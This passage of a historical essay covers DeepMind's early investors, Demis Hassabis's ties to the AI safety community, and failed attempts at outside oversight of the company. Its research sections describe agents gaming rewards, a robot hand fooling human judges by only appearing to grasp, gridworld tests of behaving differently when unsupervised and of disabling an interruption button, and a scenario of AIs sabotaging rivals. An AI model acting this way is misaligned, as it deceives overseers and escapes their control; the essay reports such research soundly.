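|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
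| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $252 million |

Founders Fund owned more of DeepMind than any one founder but less than the three combined, who held about 31 percent. The founders may also have had share options, which are not included in the return.

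### Thiel and Founders Fund

Thiel invested in DeepMind's first round in 2010. The New York Times put the amount at about $2.25 million, and Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) repeats that figure. According to JPT, DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. His share was worth roughly $2.2 million in 2010, which agrees with the New York Times figure. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Mallaby said $2 million, which looks like the same sum rounded down.

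Mallaby also said that the money bought 50 percent of the company, which is harder to fit with the share register. If Thiel's £1.4 million had bought half, the whole £2 million would have bought about 71 percent at the same price per share, leaving the founders with 29 percent at most. Later rounds would normally have reduced that, yet the founders still held 31 percent when they sold. It seems more likely that all the first investors together got about half, and Thiel about 35 percent.

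Thiel believed in the technology. JPT reports that at the 2009 Singularity Summit he said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, he was also comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few other people would have backed it. An investor who is right about an unpopular company can buy a large stake cheaply. None of these accounts gives fear of AI as one of his reasons.

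Luke Nosek, a Founders Fund partner who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, sat on DeepMind's board. DeepMind told Pulse Nigeria that the founders always had a majority on the board, so Nosek could not overrule them. But British companies need 75 percent of the shareholder vote to change their articles, the rules that govern the company. If all DeepMind's shares carried equal votes, Founders Fund could have blocked any such change on its own.

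JPT puts the return for Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000 percent, or about 50 times their money. The register's figures suggest a higher return for Founders Fund. At a price of $600 million for DeepMind, its shares were worth $164 million, about 73 times its initial investment of $2.25 million. The fund may have bought more shares in a later round, which would lower the multiple, or JPT's figure may be a rough average for several investors.

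### Jaan Tallinn's reasons

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his money as one of the builders of Skype. Fortune (2020) cites an estimate of $900 million for his wealth in 2019 and calls him an early investor in DeepMind. He took no part in the first funding round. His investment fund joined only in the second and third, Series B and Series C, and ended up with about 1 percent of DeepMind, worth around $6.5 million at the sale. Some people write that Thiel and Tallinn funded the company, as though they had started it off together, and Tallinn corrected one such statement in 2025.

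Tallinn was worried about AI before DeepMind existed. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he was a sceptic until March 2009, when he talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. He told Semafor that his philosophy as an investor was "to displace money that doesn't care". If somebody was going to fund AI companies anyway, he wanted it to be somebody who worried about the consequences.

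Tallinn said this more than a decade after DeepMind was founded, but his correspondence from the time supports it. The phone call and emails in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) date from May and June 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell was trying to decide whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who doesn't ask whether the search for a cure will also produce something he can sell.

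Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might soon come up with insights that changed people's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google, and said he would look to "neuroscientists and AGI startups" instead. DeepMind was an AGI startup run by a neuroscientist, so the remark explains why such a company would interest him. He didn't name DeepMind, so the remark doesn't establish whether he had invested yet.

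He also said that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of only two to five. In his experience, people who developed AI for narrow purposes usually hadn't heard of the dangers, and those who had could often trace their awareness to the institute. A founder like Legg, who had written about the risk in his thesis, would have stood out.

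Tallinn was already thinking about a race, however, when he called for more research groups. In one email, he asked Karnofsky to imagine several groups, each with a powerful AI that could predict the results of any plan. He thought they would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make their own system the strongest, to keep it running without waiting for people, and to sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought that whoever switched on the first such machine would probably win outright. A careful new company would increase the number of people working on safety, but it would also be another competitor in that race.

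Tallinn was open about his fears. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?*, a physicist's blog post from August 2011, describes him telling a physics conference in Copenhagen that AI superior to humans would wipe them out, and reports that he wanted more people to think about the risk. DeepMind's founders could easily have found out that he was an investor who feared AI.

### What a 1 percent stake could buy

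Tallinn's votes as a shareholder gave him very little power. Under British company law, shareholders normally need 5 percent of the votes to force a meeting and more than 25 percent to block a change to the company's articles. Even Musk's holding was too small to do either.

A seat on the board gave Tallinn more influence than his shares did. Semafor says he was a member of DeepMind's board, and SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography, calls him a former "investor director". Directors can see the accounts and plans, question the founders and vote on major decisions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* describes his role as part of his general approach of having "a seat at the table" at organisations he feared might take too much risk. Investors with 1 percent don't usually get board seats, so presumably someone at DeepMind or among its larger investors wanted him there.

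But the founders could outvote him and everybody else. Directors of British companies also have a legal duty to promote the company's success, so he could not properly have used his position just to slow DeepMind down. He could find out what was happening and try to persuade people. This might have mattered a good deal if the founders already took the risks seriously, but it would have been little use otherwise.

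Tallinn's idea of displacing money from careless investors works only if another investor was waiting to buy the same shares. In that case, his purchase changed who owned 1 percent of the company but gave DeepMind nothing extra to spend. If nobody was waiting, his money let DeepMind hire or buy a little more than it otherwise could. The second case seems at least as likely, because the company had trouble raising money in its later years. In both cases, the amount was probably too small to make much difference, and most of what he got for it was access.

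His later behaviour suggests that he came to a similar view about the importance of the board. When he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, he argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, whom he trusted to represent his concerns, and did not take one himself. By 2023 he thought his strategy of investing in AI companies had failed.

### Musk and the smaller backers

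Mallaby said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded both of them. Musk said his project was the most important in the world, because a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to go if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

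At some point before the sale, Musk bought a small stake, which he held through a trust. He explained why in a 2014 interview on the American business channel CNBC. According to Fortune (2017), he was worried about "scary outcomes" like those in the *Terminator* films, and said that he just liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" with AI and was not investing for profit.

Musk said that money wasn't the point only after Google had bought the company and he had been paid for his shares, so he risked nothing by saying it. Still, a few million dollars' profit could hardly have mattered to someone with his fortune, and his explanation fits his conversation with Hassabis. Mallaby gives more weight to ambition, saying Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Musk's later attempt to buy the whole company fits either explanation, since he may have decided that watching a dangerous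 project was not enough, or he may have wanted the project for himself.

According to Millicosm's summary of Mallaby's book, Musk bragged about his small stake to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, and this brought DeepMind to Google's attention. Musk probably didn't want that. Page might have noticed DeepMind soon anyway. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and JPT reports that early in his career Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

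LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, a page from an online database of powerful people and organisations, lists Horizons Ventures among DeepMind's owners, but gives no date, funding round or amount for its investment. Horizons manages money for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing and, as a venture capital firm, presumably wanted a return. The page also lists Scott Banister, who had founded the internet security company IronPort. The database is weaker evidence than the share register, but the 39 percent belonging to "everyone else" is large enough to include both. Hinton's few shares, worth about half a million dollars, cannot have paid for much of DeepMind's research.

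### Why Thiel stopped investing

By late 2012 Thiel had decided not to put more money into DeepMind. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel's partners at Founders Fund wanted to know where the product was. Hassabis thought this an absurd question about what he saw as the biggest invention in human history. But the partners were managing other people's money, and such a fund has to sell its investments within a limited number of years.

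According to the LessWrong review, Thiel thought that DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Few people outside the field had heard of an AGI company in 2012, but that autumn Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet, and big technology companies began competing for people who knew how to build such systems. Thiel had been able to buy in cheaply in 2010 because almost nobody else was interested. Two years later the same investment would have cost him far more, and DeepMind had to pay its researchers more to keep them.

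Thiel stopped investing when the price rose, as an investor looking for profit might. Someone who mainly wanted AGI to arrive sooner, or to keep watch on the people building it, would have had more reason to invest once the technology had started to work. Thiel's belief in AGI probably explains why he made the first investment when hardly anyone else would, but it was not strong enough to keep him investing regardless of price.

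Hassabis then had to look elsewhere for money. He was soon spending half his time in California trying to raise it, which he hated, and London's venture capitalists were unlikely to provide enough. *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (Phillips, 2026) claims that in January 2014 DeepMind lacked the capital it needed because its backers had "reneged on funding commitments". This is a stronger claim than the other accounts make, since declining to invest again doesn't break a promise. January 2014 is also too late for the start of the crisis, because Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google.

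JPT, however, says Hassabis did not need to sell. There was "plenty of cash on hand", and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. The article relies on 25 people, most of them anonymous, and Hassabis refused to be interviewed. Mallaby talked to him at length, but Hassabis had his own reasons to describe the sale as unavoidable.

Both accounts could be right. DeepMind may have had enough cash to pay its staff for the time being, but far too little for what Hassabis wanted to do. Its later financial statements show that in 2015, under Google, it lost £54.3 million, of which £44.3 million went on staff costs. At that rate, the £2 million it had raised at the beginning would have lasted less than two weeks. By 2017 the annual loss was £282 million. An independent DeepMind might have grown more slowly, but it would have been competing for researchers with companies that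 could afford such losses.

### Facebook, Musk and Google

Facebook was the other large company that wanted to buy DeepMind. Hassabis went to dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house in California, partly to find a second bidder and put pressure on Google. As Mallaby tells it, Zuckerberg was delighted by AI and promised to make it central to Facebook. Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as delighted by those. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much more important AI was.

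Facebook offered more money than Google, according to the LessWrong review. If so, Hassabis turned down the higher offer, and his investors either agreed or could not stop him. The dinner story, which comes from his side, makes the choice look like a matter of principle. The offers also had practical differences, though apparently not over location at first, since Pulse Nigeria, citing the technology publication The Information, says both Google and Facebook wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley.

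Musk's bid was closer to what one might have expected a worried investor to support. He warned Hassabis about letting a big corporation control AGI and, in Phillips's account, offered an alternative through Tesla and SpaceX. Hassabis objected that Musk had no serious computing power. It was also doubtful that Musk could raise enough money without Thiel. Mallaby's book apparently gives few details of the bid, and accounts differ on whether Musk or Google offered DeepMind more independence.

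The argument about money looks a little weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised enormous sums without selling themselves outright. But they did so after AI had become far more impressive, and they took much of the money from large technology companies. In 2026 Sherwood News reported that Google planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Hassabis would have found it much harder to get that kind of backing in 2013, when DeepMind's best results were on old Atari video games.

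Google had the computers and the money, and Page was interested in AGI for its own sake. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes a rich parent company as the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic still lacked. Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google and negotiated conditions on independence and safety as well as a price.

### What Google paid

Google did not announce a price, and published figures range from about $400 million to $658 million. Sherwood News was still reporting about $400 million in 2026. Business Insider India reports more than $500 million, JPT and Pulse Nigeria report $600 million, Phillips reports about $650 million, and Mallaby reports £400 million, or $658 million.

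The two highest figures are the same price, since £400 million was worth a little over $650 million in January 2014. The $600 million figure is probably a rounder estimate of that price, and "more than $500 million" is consistent with all three. Only $400 million really conflicts with the rest. It may have started as an early underestimate, or somebody may have confused pounds with dollars.

Pulse Nigeria converts $600 million to £463 million, well above Mallaby's £400 million. It seems to have used a later exchange rate, from after the pound had fallen. At the rate implied by Mallaby's figures, $600 million was about £365 million. The best estimate is therefore £400 million, or roughly $650 million. JPT's guess is that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million. His registered shares suggest somewhat less, since 20.9 percent of £400 million is £84 million, but share options could account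 for the difference.

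## Demis Hassabis and the AI safety community, 2010 to 2017

Demis Hassabis said little in public about the dangers of AI before he sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014. Over the next three years he helped organise a conference on the subject, signed two sets of public commitments and warned against a race to build AGI. DeepMind also published some early experiments on making machine learning systems safe.

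It is unclear whether Hassabis was part of the early AI risk community or of the larger AI safety movement that grew out of it. According to Millicosm, Mallaby's biography says that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its belief that AI would be safest in the hands of a "singleton".

### The singleton hope

Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world in which a single authority makes the most important decisions. In accounts of DeepMind, it usually has a narrower meaning. *The God Machine*, a Hidden Forces podcast interview with Mallaby, describes a single safety-minded laboratory that develops AGI on behalf of all humanity.

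The main argument for a singleton is that it would have time to be careful. Suppose a company has built a system that may be dangerous and wants to test it for a year. It can do so if its closest rival is two years behind, but if the rival is one month behind, it has to skip most of the tests or risk letting somebody less careful get there first. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) includes a simple model of such a race, in which each team decides how much speed to give up for safety. Adding teams generally makes the outcome more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead.

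Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project's secret laboratory in New Mexico and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains to save humanity from aliens. Mallaby writes that the idea "bubbled up in conversation periodically", so it was probably more of a daydream than a plan.

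It was also an optimistic idea. The best researchers would have to be willing to join one project and take direction from whoever ran it. No outside group could be close to catching up, and the project's discoveries would have to stay secret. The project would then have to spend its extra time on safety, even if its owners already had a product they could sell. The people in charge would also have to be trustworthy, because no rival would be strong enough to stop them.

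The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. The American government could bring so many physicists together because of the war, and it did so because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so the project was part of a race. The physicist Klaus Fuchs also leaked details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

Hassabis was closer on this question to the Singularity Institute than to Legg, who had criticised the institute for betting on a single project. But the difference may have been smaller than it sounds, because Legg's parent organisation would also have been a singleton if it had controlled every serious team.

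In Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby says that Hassabis has long advocated an international body for AI modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Governments would set the rules together, which partly answers the question of who would be in charge. But the original hope for a singleton suffered a serious blow in December 2015, when Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a rival, months after Musk had attended a DeepMind oversight meeting at SpaceX. Mallaby writes that believers in a singleton saw this as "the Fall".

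### Bostrom's book and the Oxford meetings

There is good evidence that Hassabis talked to Bostrom before *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks him and Legg for "extensive discussions" that helped to clarify his thinking. He doesn't say there what they discussed or whether they agreed. The list of 60 names includes Yudkowsky, Musk and Tallinn, but also the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Neither Hassabis nor Legg is among the eleven people Bostrom separately thanks for especially detailed comments.

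Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable that could almost be about DeepMind. Some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them build nests. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. Bostrom dedicates the book to the sparrow who asked. But the few sparrows who stay behind find it extremely difficult to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. Legg made the same argument for starting to build AI.

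Hassabis's lectures in these years were mostly about what DeepMind could do. The abstract for his May 2014 talk at University College London described breakthroughs towards general AI and did not mention risk. In February 2016 he lectured at Oxford's Sheldonian Theatre. The university's notice, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (2016), listed his topics as the latest research, its future effect on science and healthcare, and what AI might teach people about the human mind. The lecture was on the computer science department's programme and was not a Future of Humanity Institute event.

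By then DeepMind's researchers had regular dealings with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In its review of 2016, the institute reported weekly meetings with DeepMind on technical AI safety and a monthly seminar that alternated between Oxford and London. The institute had hired Jan Leike that year, and he soon moved to DeepMind but remained an associate of the institute. The claim of weekly meetings is fairly specific, which makes it more believable, though the institute was raising money and had reason to advertise its ties to a famous company.

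The best-known result was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. It defined what it would mean for a learning agent not to resist interruption. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), it also showed that some agents already met the definition and others needed only easy changes. Later researchers took up the problem of shutting AI systems down, but this solution stayed mostly theoretical. MIRI (2016) described the press coverage as "often hyperbolic". Hassabis and Legg both pinned tweets about the paper, which is the only personal involvement by Hassabis that the institute's review mentions.

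### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, held its first large AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee. Serving on the committee was a much bigger commitment than giving a talk at the 2010 Singularity Summit.

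On the Sunday morning, Hassabis spoke in a session about how and when people would create human-level AI. The organisers left questions about ethics and machines' goals for the afternoon, when Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks on the intelligence explosion. Legg and Yudkowsky were both on the panel for that session. The organisers kept journalists out and shared talks only with the speakers' permission. They posted several speakers' slides but none from Hassabis, so he may have discussed the risks without there being a public record of it.

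That month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that they should work reliably and do what people want. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, DeepMind's founders signed it, along with research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The letter did not mention extinction, and someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could have signed it in good conscience.

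The signatures did lead to funding for safety research. Musk said he was committing $10 million because so many leading researchers had called safety important. The programme later gave grants to people including Bostrom and Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI and worked with DeepMind on its most influential safety paper. But the Puerto Rico meeting also brought together several of DeepMind's future competitors, including Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI before the end of the year.

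### The year of AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. The match gave Hassabis a much larger audience, and the public wanted to know whether they should be afraid of AI.

Hassabis was mostly reassuring about the risks of AI. In Burton-Hill's *The Superhero of Artificial Intelligence*, a newspaper profile from early that year, he said that computers were still far from matching the human mind and that people would always set the machines' goals, though he accepted that the risks needed thought. getAbstract's summary of the profile, published under the same title, adds that Hassabis suspected he had talked the physicist Stephen Hawking out of his reservations about AI.

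If Hassabis did calm Hawking down, the effect didn't last. In October 2016 Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

In his remark about goals, Hassabis also failed to address the worry Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described for years, that people would set the wrong goal by mistake. DeepMind's own safety researchers were studying this problem at the time. Hassabis may have been simplifying for general readers, but someone who knew his views only from this interview would have thought he had hardly heard the argument.

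### Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the full programme. None of DeepMind's founders was on the organising committee this time, but all three took part. Hassabis gave a talk on creating human-level AI and then joined a panel on the same subject. In the afternoon he joined a panel on superintelligence with Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn, Kurzweil, Selman, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris.

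The chair asked whether superintelligence was possible and whether it would happen. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* reports that everybody considered it possible, and that everybody thought it would happen except Bostrom, who said "probably", and Musk, who was joking. Hassabis had therefore publicly accepted one of the community's central claims, which the AAAI's panel of leading researchers had treated with scepticism less than ten years earlier.

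His longest remarks were about haste. According to a rough transcription in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, he suggested that the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures, such as verifying their systems before going further, even if it took three years. When someone asked him for a problem to work on immediately, he named coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety because safety didn't make their systems more capable and might even hold them back. He expected coordination to be especially hard for national governments. *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of lecture slides by Dafoe, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, quotes the same passage in almost the same words, so the transcription is probably accurate there.

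Bostrom told the panel that development could go slowly only if a single project was far enough ahead to stop and think. Hassabis wanted the same pause but proposed to get it by agreement among several developers. OpenAI had existed for a year by then, so agreement may have been all he could realistically ask for. He said people had not thought enough about how many advanced AIs there should be or who should set their goals. This was more careful than what he had told Burton-Hill, and he came close to asking whether there should be a singleton.

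The conference also produced 23 principles for AI research, which the Future of Life Institute published as an open letter. An encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, names Hassabis among the signatories, who included 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people. Signatories endorsed the whole list. In the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), four of the principles bear directly on AGI:

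- Principle 5 asks teams to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety.
- Principle 21 calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, in proportion to their expected impact.
- Principle 22 asks for strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves.
- Principle 23 says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

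The last of these was an interesting commitment for someone who worked for Google, because it allows a single project but not one that serves its owner. None of the principles has a deadline or means of enforcement, and a company could race as fast as it liked while sincerely believing it was honouring them all. Hassabis has kept returning to the subject, and eight years later Axios (2025) reported another warning from him about the hazards of a race.

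### Learning from human preferences

DeepMind's most important early safety paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, came out in June 2017. Six researchers wrote it, including Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI and Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg at DeepMind. They wanted to train an AI to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a good backflip.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that gives the agent a reward, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible. Christiano and his colleagues had the agent learn the reward from people instead:

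1. The agent acts in a simulated world, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour, each lasting a second or two, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to assign rewards that fit the person's choices.
4. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, its behaviour changes, and the person compares new clips.

The predictor adds up the rewards it predicts over each clip to get totals A and B. It then estimates the chance that the person prefers the first clip as e^A / (e^A + e^B). If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance is about 73 percent. If the person picks the second clip, training adjusts the network to narrow the gap between the totals. The researchers trained several predictors at once and mostly asked people about clips on which the predictors disagreed, to avoid wasting questions.

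This worked surprisingly well. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game *Enduro*, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's own score, because people gave them credit for trying to overtake before they could manage it. In *Q\*bert* the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because people found the short clips confusing.

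The method also failed in a worrying way. When the researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and this satisfied the person judging the clips. The failure was a small, harmless version of Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI that makes people smile.

OpenAI later used a version of the technique to turn its language models into ChatGPT, and the technique became a standard part of training chatbots. DeepMind's safety researchers had thus helped create ChatGPT, and *The God Machine* describes its release as destroying what remained of the singleton hope.

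### AI Safety Gridworlds

In November 2017, Leike, Martic, Victoria Krakovna, Legg and four colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an attempt to turn long-standing worries about AI into tests that anyone could run. Each test is a video game on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent sees a reward, and most of the tests also have a score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers really wanted.

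The tests cover eight safety problems, including these five:

| Problem | What happens on the grid | What the designers want |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | One square stops the agent half the time, and a button elsewhere turns this off | The agent leaves the button alone |
| Absent supervisor | A forbidden shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present | The agent takes the long way round every time |
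| Side effects | A box blocks the way, and the quickest push leaves it stuck in a corner for good | The agent moves the box so that it can be moved back |
| Gaming the reward | The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and one square makes them all look watered | The agent waters the tomatoes |
| Changed conditions | The agent learns on one map and then faces another with the lava in a different place | The agent stays out of the lava |

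The researchers tried two well-known learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Where the reward and the hidden score differed, the agents generally learned to collect a high reward and did badly on the hidden score. They also did poorly when the lava moved. Leike and his colleagues were not surprised, since the algorithms were not designed for these problems and the agents could not see the hidden score. Programmers could fix any one grid by correcting its reward, but in a complicated world they will sometimes get the reward wrong without noticing.

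DeepMind's researchers had developed Rainbow, so the company was publishing failures of its own technology. But an agent on a ten-by-ten grid can't do anything very clever, and a method that passes the tests could easily fail elsewhere. Researchers used the grids for some years, especially to study side effects, before most safety testing moved to language models.

Several of these researchers came from the AI safety community. Leike had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Krakovna had helped organise the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences. Legg was an author of both 2017 papers. Hassabis was not an author of either, or of the 2016 paper on interruption.

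### Conviction or goodwill

One could read all this as evidence that Hassabis took the danger seriously, or as an easy way to win the goodwill of people he needed. In 2010 those people were investors like Thiel, and later they were researchers, journalists and governments. Most of what he did in public fits either reading. Signing a letter takes little effort, and a company that wants to hire idealistic scientists benefits from being known as the responsible one.

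Hassabis's behaviour after the sale to Google counts against the idea that he only wanted the community's money. He no longer needed Thiel or Tallinn to pay his staff, so he could have stopped engaging with the community. Instead he became more involved, and DeepMind hired safety researchers and let them work with a direct competitor. In an undated interview with the Academy of Achievement, Hassabis said that he and his colleagues had thought about the ethics of AI "from the start of DeepMind and even before". People often make such claims in hindsight, but his choice of Legg as a co-founder supports this one.

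Hassabis was probably sincere in his concern about AI risk, but it is less clear how much it affected his decisions. There is no known case from these years in which he delayed or abandoned a project because of the risk, and the public evidence suggests that Legg and the researchers around him did most of the day-to-day safety work. By 2015 Hassabis was a regular and useful ally of the AI safety community, but he never argued about the danger at length in public, as its members often did.

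Hassabis's hope that one careful laboratory would build AGI is the best evidence that he shared the community's way of thinking, but even this was convenient for him. He already ran a laboratory that he considered careful, so the hope gave him an excellent reason to go as fast as he could.

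## Attempts to put DeepMind under outside oversight

When Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, he wanted promises about safety as well as money. Google agreed not to let militaries use DeepMind's technology and to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's founders then spent years trying unsuccessfully to get stronger safeguards. By 2026 Google was supplying its AI models to the Pentagon for any lawful purpose.

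### The terms of the sale

Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders depend on what people have said about it. The evidence that it barred military use is fairly good. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in 2026, discusses it in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay for the online AI publication Transformer. He quotes Hassabis as saying the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis about the contract directly in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Hassabis defended Google's later work with governments but did not deny that he had signed such a contract. It is still unclear whether the bar had an end date, or whether it covered systems that DeepMind might later build with the rest of Google.

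News reports at the time said that DeepMind had pushed for the ethics board. Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, which reposts an Ars Technica article, described a board that could determine how Google could use AI research. An MIT Technology Review profile quoted by 9to5Google described a more modest board, which Hassabis was setting up "inside Google" to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including one with American military contracts. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board, and whether this was a routine precaution or a last attempt to prevent human extinction.

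Mustafa Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an oversight board, according to a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. This is a little surprising, because Shane Legg had a much longer record of worrying about AGI. None of these accounts credits an investor with the terms, although Jaan Tallinn had been on DeepMind's board and would have been a natural ally.

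The most detailed description of the board's powers came five years later, in Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a feature for the magazine *1843*. Relying on a single anonymous source who knew about the deal, Hodson reported that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale. Senior London barristers had reportedly drawn up the agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. A second source said that all three founders were on the board, but the full membership is not public. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

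If the report is right, the board had legal power over AGI, which did not exist yet, but apparently not over DeepMind's ordinary work, including systems that Google could sell. Somebody would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI, and there is no agreed threshold. A company that wanted to keep control of its systems could keep saying they were not yet AGI.

### The meeting at SpaceX

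The board held its first meeting in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. The idea was for DeepMind to explain its plans to a few influential outsiders, who could then advise it on safety.

Musk co-founded OpenAI before the end of the year, and Hoffman was one of its first donors. According to a passage of Mallaby's biography quoted in the LessWrong review, Hassabis was angry because he had invited the two men in good faith, and they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard "to double-cross him".

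This is largely Hassabis's account. Musk had wanted to buy DeepMind himself and was still bitter a year later. He had also reacted badly when Google's Larry Page told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. He might well have backed a rival even if he had not attended the meeting.

Still, DeepMind had an understandable reason not to hold another meeting. An overseer needs to know what a company is planning, and in 2015 many of the people who took AGI seriously enough to be useful might also have wanted to build it. Musk had the money to do so and nothing to stop him. DeepMind could have looked for members with no interest in starting a company, or asked members to sign an agreement not to compete. It seems to have let the board lapse instead. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, sums up 2015 as "one informal meeting; then effectively abandoned" in a timeline reproduced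 in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary from July 2026.

In 2019, however, Hodson's sources spoke of the Ethics Board as if it still existed. Both accounts may be true, because a board that gains its powers only when AGI arrives can remain in a contract for years without meeting.

### Oversight of DeepMind's health work

Suleyman tried more open oversight for DeepMind's medical work. In February 2016 he launched DeepMind Health, which planned to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because this required access to medical records, he set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. The information commissioner, who enforces Britain's data protection law, later found that one of DeepMind's partner hospitals had broken it in handling patient data.

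In November 2018 Google announced its own health division. Days later DeepMind said that the team behind its hospital app would move there, and the panel overseeing the team came to an end. Google could remove the oversight by moving the team, without having to overrule the panel.

DeepMind had meanwhile started a research unit called Ethics & Society to study the effects of AI on the world. In announcing the unit, DeepMind (2017) said that all uses of AI should remain "under meaningful human control". DeepMind gave no sign that the unit could block a project.

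### The plan for a nine-member board

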